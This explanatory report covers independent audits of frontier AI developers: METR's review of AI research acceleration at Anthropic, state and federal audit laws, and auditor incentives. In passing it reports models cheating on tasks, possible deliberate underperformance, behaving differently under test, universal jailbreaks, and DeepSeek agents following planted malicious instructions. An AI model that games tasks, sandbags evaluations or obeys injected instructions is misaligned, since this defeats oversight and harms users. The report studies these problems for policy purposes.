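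Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results hold outside the test. But he also sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing any long-term goal beyond it. Auditors can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. These checks make a clean result more credible, but they probably cannot yet rule out that the model behaves differently when tested.

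Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed its filters between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so an audit of the older filters would be weak evidence about the newer ones. Even if the model stays the same, a new tool or a looser filter can change what people can do with it.

Brundage and colleagues want certificates that expire or drop to a lower level when something important changes. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Experts have not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will be constantly repeating reviews, but a threshold that is too high will leave customers relying on certificates that no longer describe the product they use.

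Finally, an auditor cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. For Mythos 5.1 and CB-2, an auditor could check the evidence and give an opinion on whether it supported Anthropic's conclusion. But someone would still have to decide whether a model whose help biologists rated at 2 out of 4 is safe enough to release.

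## What have outside assessments of AI developers found?

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, with access that resembled an AAL-2 audit. METR investigated only how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Most other outside assessments have been narrower. Some reviewed the developer's own risk report, and others tested a single model.

### Is AI doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress?

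Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold behind the dispute over Mythos 5.2 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other causes. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors) that by this point Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development.

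Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below double, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly be more than double, so it expressed less certainty than in the public version.

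METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, meaning that a company would make 1.97 years of progress at the old pace in a single year. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording may have been literally true, but readers could not have guessed from it how close the company was to its threshold of a doubling.

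In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed about the threshold, which is meant as an early warning, and thought those models had plausibly crossed it already.

METR conducted its own assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased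 models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a checkable answer, and METR doesn't know whether progress on less clearly specified work has sped up as much. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built by combining scores from many benchmarks.

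| Estimate | Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Progress on well-specified tasks, using public and redacted evidence |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Benchmark scores since October 2025 |
| AECI with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same scores |
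| Toby Ord's reading of AECI | About 1.4 times | The same scores, with a one-off jump for a larger model |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | About 12 times | Their personal productivity with the best internal model |

Ord, a philosopher, argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change of pace. The objection is reasonable because one exceptional model can make a trend look steeper. METR replied in part with its data on later, unreleased Anthropic models, which made a lasting change look more likely. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced.

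The staff's estimate of 12 times comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. It doesn't contradict a doubling of overall progress, though. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, starts from a simple model in which researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays on its old path, doubling the rate of discovery takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra thinks discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not accelerated. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so she guesses that staff would now need to be about 10 times as productive. The agreement with the polls is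 encouraging, but several of her inputs are guesses.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the increase in pace. It subjectively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, so if the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

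### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose both that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

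Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He added that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, many of which matched his own.

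His reason for the redactions is serious. If METR is right to worry about the pace of AI research, publishing the methods behind it could make the problem worse. But the redactions have distorted the public debate. Critics such as Ord have focused on the AECI scores because they can see them. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that those scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second assessor with the same access could reduce that reliance without publishing anything sensitive. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

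In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its stock market filings that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after the assessment, it said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on future models, but not on anything it had observed in current ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion that Cotra had drawn from METR's report, but without conceding that it had already observed a doubling. By then it had read METR's unredacted findings, but nothing public shows whether they changed its mind or whether its lawyers and researchers were already moving toward that conclusion.

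On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its listing papers of 26 October, before METR published anything. Outsiders cannot check either measure from public evidence, but an evaluator inside the company could easily verify both. McCandlish says Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators.

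METR also assessed OpenAI's internal monitoring, where in October 2026 outsiders with deep access reported gaps in coverage, and the company extended it.

### Reviews that supported a developer, and one that did not

An assessor can also confirm what a developer says. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether the model could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research or escaping human control, and concluded that this was unlikely. This agreed with OpenAI's own judgement that GPT-5 was below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

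One difficulty was that a model might score badly on purpose. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of this text helped show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but they were still OpenAI's own claims.

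METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI then had some material removed from the published evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR said the removed material was details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about the interim report, and that none of it affected the conclusions. This list is more useful to readers than a statement that redactions exist, because it narrows down what might be missing.

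METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since late 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the first, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed METR unredacted drafts. METR considered the review close to the kind of scrutiny it wants to see, but warned that the methods used would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

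A later review was much more critical. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this rating, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the research alone. Six months later, METR reported that this was happening at Anthropic.

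In May, METR showed that the argument for calling the risk low was weak, but not that the risk was high. It could make that criticism largely by reading the report closely, much as the LessWrong reviewers did with CB-2, but it needed the data to go further. In an updated review, METR noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects with Anthropic, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out.

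Anthropic has also revised reports that METR was reviewing. METR reviewed the February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a new version on 3 March and prepared a second review. Readers need to check which version a review covers.

The terms of these reviews vary considerably. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did neither. The three METR researchers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto right is a problem, because the public would not know about a review that a company had blocked. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal report, and they expected different terms in future.

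The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) supports the claim that some developers' safeguards have become much stronger, but contradicts any claim that they cannot be broken. In every system they tested, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a range of dangerous requests. But between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute didn't name the two models, so a customer cannot tell which developer's safeguards took longer to break.

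### Testing DeepSeek without its permission

All these assessors needed a developer's cooperation, but CAISI could test DeepSeek without it because the Chinese company publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Testers can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, and the company cannot redact what they find.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three of its models (R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, such as an order to send a user's passwords to an attacker. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also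 reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

In a paper on R1 that *Nature* published the same month, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate and said that its risk-control system, a filter around the hosted service, raised safety to a higher standard. CAISI's results are consistent with the moderate rating, but CAISI did not test whether the risk-control system improves safety.

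DeepSeek's service had completed the CAC's filing, but CAISI's results are limited evidence that the Chinese review failed. The filing covers the hosted service with its filters, while CAISI tested the model's weights without those filters. Chinese officials can also test a model with the filters off, but the national standard does not call for jailbreak tests. A model could refuse 95% of dangerous questions asked plainly, as the standard requires, and still answer 94% of them after a jailbreak. R1-0528 was also an update, and DeepSeek's single registry entry does not show whether officials tested it separately.

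Results can also depend on the language used in testing. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found that the model censored political answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English. Officials in Beijing and Washington could therefore each test the same model carefully and describe it quite differently.

CAISI also belongs to a rival government. It evaluated DeepSeek under an American plan to win the AI race, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This gives CAISI a reason to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly, and its measure of Chinese government narratives could well be one of them. But a sceptic can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat the jailbreak tests, whereas outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

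CAISI's test is the more relevant of the two for someone outside China who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own server, because they get the model without the filters that DeepSeek filed with the CAC. CAISI's results probably overstate the danger from harmful answers for users of DeepSeek's own app, though a filter for prohibited content might do little to stop an agent from following planted instructions.

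### What outsiders added, and whose consent they needed

The table compares what each assessment added to the public record and what the developer could have prevented.

| Assessment | Access | What it added | What depended on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks with internal data and staff | A doubling in the pace of progress, and a more uncertain private estimate than the public one | Access, each request for data, and what METR could publish |
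| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | The model before release, its reasoning and answers to a checklist | Independent support for a low-risk judgement, and many cases of cheating on tasks | Access, the truth of the answers, and redactions |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | The model before release, with filters off | Almost no refusals of requests about evading DNA screening | Access, and whether to fix the problem |
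| UK AI Security Institute on safeguards, 2025 | Models from several developers | A jailbreak for every system, but much more effort for a newer one | Access to any unreleased model or special version |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Downloaded weights | High rates of agent hijacking and jailbreaking | Only the decision to publish the weights |

METR's assessment of Anthropic also revealed unreleased models that the public could not have tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's August report had already discussed a Model 2, but not the two models that finished training after the report came out. California receives confidential summaries of the risk from internal use, so state officials may have known more. Neither New York's company register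 nor China's public list of services would have revealed such models.

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies it works with. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, since an evaluator that embarrasses a company might not be invited back. METR criticized the February report, but Anthropic still gave METR far more access a few months later.

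Developers that agree to an assessment are likely to be the ones with less to fear from it. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants. xAI, which had released Grok 4 without a model card, was not among them.

Outside assessors do not find every problem, even when developers cooperate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, describes the company's disclosure in its August report that one of its filters for chemical and biological risks had a gap it did not notice for 11 months. Anthropic then raised its past estimate of that risk. An auditor comparing the filters in service with the ones Anthropic had described might have found the gap much sooner.

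## Who would carry out the audits, and what do the laws require of them?

American developers have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders may examine their internal records, but Illinois will soon require the largest ones to open those records to a yearly audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely tracking the California and New York laws, with the audit as the most notable of a few additions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond what the other two states require.

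### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to the same large frontier developers as the California and New York laws. Each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports on new models, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor would have to check some of the company's public safety claims as well as its procedures.

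An audit could expose the three bad tests that the imaginary developer Larkfield left out of its system card. A transparency report must summarise the results of the company's risk assessments under its framework, and an auditor who found the missing tests could report the omission as a deviation from the act. An audit is less certain to reveal late incident reports, because the deadlines for those are in Section 15, outside the audit's stated scope. The auditor would still check whether Larkfield had followed its own procedures for handling incidents.

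The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in AI specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Section 10 does not explicitly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services, such as consulting, though professional auditing standards may restrict this.

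Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can make them work on its premises and limit what they write down, copy or take away. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could slow an auditor who needs to compare thousands of log entries. The audit provisions don't specify who decides what is necessary if the auditor and developer disagree.

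The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Illinois officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they would need some other legal power to see what was removed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given that state's attorney general the complete report on request, according to the text on LegiPlex.

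The attorney general can sue over failures described in an audit report, though a bad report does not in itself lead to a fine. The Illinois General Assembly set the same maximum penalties for skipping the audit as for violating the framework.

News reports give both 2027 and 2028 as the starting date. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and must publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

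### Following a weak plan

Suppose that under its framework, Larkfield will hold back a model only if the model can design and produce a new pathogen without any human help. Lark cannot do this, but it gives experts a great deal of help. If Larkfield runs every test it promised and reports the results honestly, the auditor should correctly find that it complied, even though Lark might still be too dangerous to release.

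California's SB 53 holds companies to a safety plan "of your choice", according to a description quoted in Fortune (2026). Illinois takes the same approach. The framework must cover ten subjects, and an auditor could object if Larkfield's left one out. It must also explain how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, so the auditor can check that those reviews took place. But no clause requires the auditor to judge whether the company's danger thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough.

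This is a large omission because the published frameworks contain so little. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18% against their demanding criteria. The audit would still be useful where a framework is specific, because it would show whether the company had done what it said. Nobody outside the company can establish that today.

### The audit requirements that California and New York dropped

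California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required an annual audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments in July 2025 added an annual third-party audit to its successor, SB 53, in response to recommendations from a working group that Newsom had appointed. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

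The original version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit. Some accounts still list the audit among the law's requirements, but the final text of March 2026 does not contain it. Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent to the Illinois audit in either state's law.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

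The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. People will be able to report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Illinois's audit requirement starts a year earlier, so the first auditors there may not be on any official register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's legislature has only asked a commission to study how the state might license auditors.

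### Outside testing in New York and the EU

New York's new research centre at Binghamton University will test models and help state officials review safety frameworks. It has less reason than a commercial auditor to please a developer because it doesn't need to win the next contract. But without access to developers' internal records, its researchers could find a weak filter but not a missing test result.

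The EU's Code of Practice also requires a company that signs it to have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, and be able to keep information secure. The company must give them adequate access, information and time.

A company can skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the company searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it after offering terms that no serious evaluator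 would accept. The AI Office would need to examine those terms as well as check that a search took place.

### Proposals in Congress

The federal proposals differ mainly in whether private firms or government officials would do the checking. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that required audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the auditors would have been private organisations certified by CAISI. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, also uses private auditors. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, says the government would license competing organisations and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable.

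The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to make a harder judgement than Illinois does. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the auditor would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Larkfield's weak plan could fail that test even if the company followed it perfectly.

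As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws offering more protection. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the publication Transformer compared that revision with two other major proposals. None of the three had become law by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Transformer notes that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which could leave auditors with little guidance about how much risk is acceptable.

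Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is licensing in the terms used for China's system. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do something similar with government evaluators, who could watch decisions as the company made them, whereas a yearly auditor has to reconstruct them from minutes and emails. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, however, would take 18 months to start.

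| | Who checks | What they check or decide | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | A private auditor, every year | Whether the company complied with the act and its own framework | The developer |
| California | A designated or registered auditor, if a developer wants one | Depends on the audit | The developer |
| New York | The Binghamton centre and state officials | Models and safety frameworks | The state |
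| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators, with some exceptions | What a model can do and how risky it is | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A licensed private organisation | Whether safety protocols reduce catastrophic risk enough | The developer, from a competitive market |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A federal regulator | Whether a developer may release a model | The government |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Government evaluators inside the company | Risks as they arise | The government |

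Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has proposed a separate bill that would have the National Security Agency review a model for up to 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Clearances matter most for assessing weapons and cyberattack risks, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret, but an auditor can find out whether managers ignored the safety team without one.

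### Can auditors judge safety without agreed standards?

Illinois's audit requirement drew little opposition in the legislature. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The California Chamber of Commerce argued similarly against AB 1405, warning that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal.

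Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that lawmakers had looked into who could do the work, and he pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. His reply addresses the supply of auditors more than the objection itself, because two competent firms can still disagree if nobody has told them what counts as safe. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI auditing, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on. Accountants, however, have detailed rules on matters such as when a company may record a sale as income.

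TechNet's objection is weaker against the Illinois law than it would be against the FRONTIER Act. Many of an Illinois auditor's questions have factual answers, such as whether Larkfield ran the eight tests it promised in its framework, whether it published all the results, and whether the filter in service has the settings the company tested. Deciding whether a statement was misleading or whether the company had "substantially" complied would take more judgement, but financial auditors and courts regularly make such judgements. The FRONTIER Act would require a judgement about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and specialists do not agree on that.

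Waiting for complete standards also has a drawback. American law began to require audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, when the accounting profession had few of the standards it uses now. Auditors and regulators developed many of them by dealing with real cases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called California's two laws a small step towards one. Under an earlier version of SB 813, a commission would have published both minimum standards based on state law and more advanced safety standards, according to the California State Assembly. The final law only calls for a state agency to consult working groups on which standards to use.

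OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's qualified support for much of this legislation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI backs the Illinois act, both Californian laws and the audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature. It would prefer Congress to require the assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. It also supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first federal audit mandate it has endorsed, but not the whole bill.

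A single set of federal rules would save OpenAI from repeating similar audits in several states, so the company has an interest in preferring them, though its preference could still be right. If auditors in five states each needed access to the most sensitive records, there would be more opportunities for a leak and fewer specialists available for each audit. However, Congress could replace a state requirement with a weaker one. Illinois tries to prevent this by accepting compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law includes audits at least roughly as strict.

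### A test of auditors in Gujarat

Better standards would not help much if auditors had a reason to ignore what they found. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

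They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The control group continued under the old system. In the treatment group, the researchers made several changes at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

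The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever result the factory needed.

The changes made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful about factories in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because they expected the regulator to learn of violations now that reports were more honest. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

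Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed. The experiment also dealt with pollution, which an engineer can measure again a few days later with the same instruments, while AI auditors would often be judging evidence on which honest experts disagree. But the incentives in the control group were much like those in Illinois, where the developer will choose and pay its auditor.

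### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor?

Suppose four firms are qualified to audit AI developers, and one of them is lenient. If five developers can choose their own auditors, all five may hire the lenient firm. The other three firms would lose business and have a reason to become lenient too. If a regulator assigned the auditors at random, the lenient firm would get an average of 1.25 of the five audits (5 ÷ 4), and the others would not lose business by being strict.

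Random assignment is harder with so few firms. One firm may know biology well and another computer security, and some will have conflicts of interest with a particular developer. A regulator could exclude unsuitable firms and then draw from those that remain. Even a draw between two firms would stop a developer from picking the friendlier one. None of the American laws passed so far assigns auditors at random.

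Fathom prefers to have auditors compete, with the threat of losing their licence to deter bad audits. This could work where bad audits soon lead to visible failures. With catastrophic risks, however, an auditor could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong, and earn a good income from developers who welcomed its leniency. The threat would be more credible if officials checked audits without waiting for an accident.

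A central pool would be easier to arrange, because Illinois will already charge large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the act and could collect audit fees the same way. Five audits of moderate depth a year, at about $1 million each, would cost about $5 million in total, a small sum for companies of this size. California's SB 813 instead lets developers pay their auditors directly at market rates and, like the Illinois act, forbids payments that depend on the result. That rule prevents the most blatant bribery, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

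Repeat checks could make up for some of this. If someone rechecks a random 20% of an auditor's findings, the chance of catching at least one of k false findings is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

| False findings | Chance that a recheck covers at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

An auditor who softened only the most important finding would probably not get caught, though one who softened many probably would. Regulators should therefore always recheck the conclusions that matter most, such as whether a model is below a danger threshold, and a sample of the rest. CAISI or a second auditor could do this with the same access as the first auditor.

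Rechecking works best for findings about records. If an auditor certified that Larkfield had published all its test results, a second team could open the same logs to check. Repeating a test of the model is less conclusive, because two honest teams can get different results. This also makes it risky to pay AI auditors for accuracy, as the researchers in Gujarat paid theirs in the second year. If accuracy can't be measured reliably, auditors might earn their bonus by reporting what they expect the checkers to find.

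The Gujarat reforms are less helpful on access. An engineer can measure emissions directly at the chimney, but an AI auditor sees only the computers and documents that the company reveals. If a regulator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can at least complain about missing records without risking the next contract.

### Few firms and shared staff

Didech's confidence about the supply of auditors is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Security and Technology's (2026) comments on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation. The institute writes that policymakers would have to build a system of private assessors from scratch. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

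METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks and answered one question about the company. Doing the same at five companies would take one such team 55 weeks, and an Illinois audit has to cover a much wider range of subjects, though probably in less depth. Accounting firms have plenty of people who can examine release procedures and access lists, but far fewer who can tell whether a biology test was too easy. For that work, they would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the developers and the government.

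Those specialists often move between auditors and developers, and an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced these rules with weaker ones. Auditors must avoid relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, but they can apply as soon as it ends.

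A strict ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors, because a specialist who audited every leading developer would have almost nowhere else to work for a year. A narrower rule could apply only to senior auditors, as in American financial auditing, where a company's auditor generally has to stop auditing it if a member of the audit team has become the company's chief financial officer within the past year.

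Government assessors would not depend on developers for fees, but they would have some of the same problems. CAISI's director, who served only briefly, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly lost the job because of political worries about one of those companies. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that a requirement for CAISI to assess models before release would work only as well as the agency's staff and tools allowed. If the staff could not keep up with new releases, developers would either wait for a review or get a superficial one.

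### What happens to an auditor who gets it wrong?

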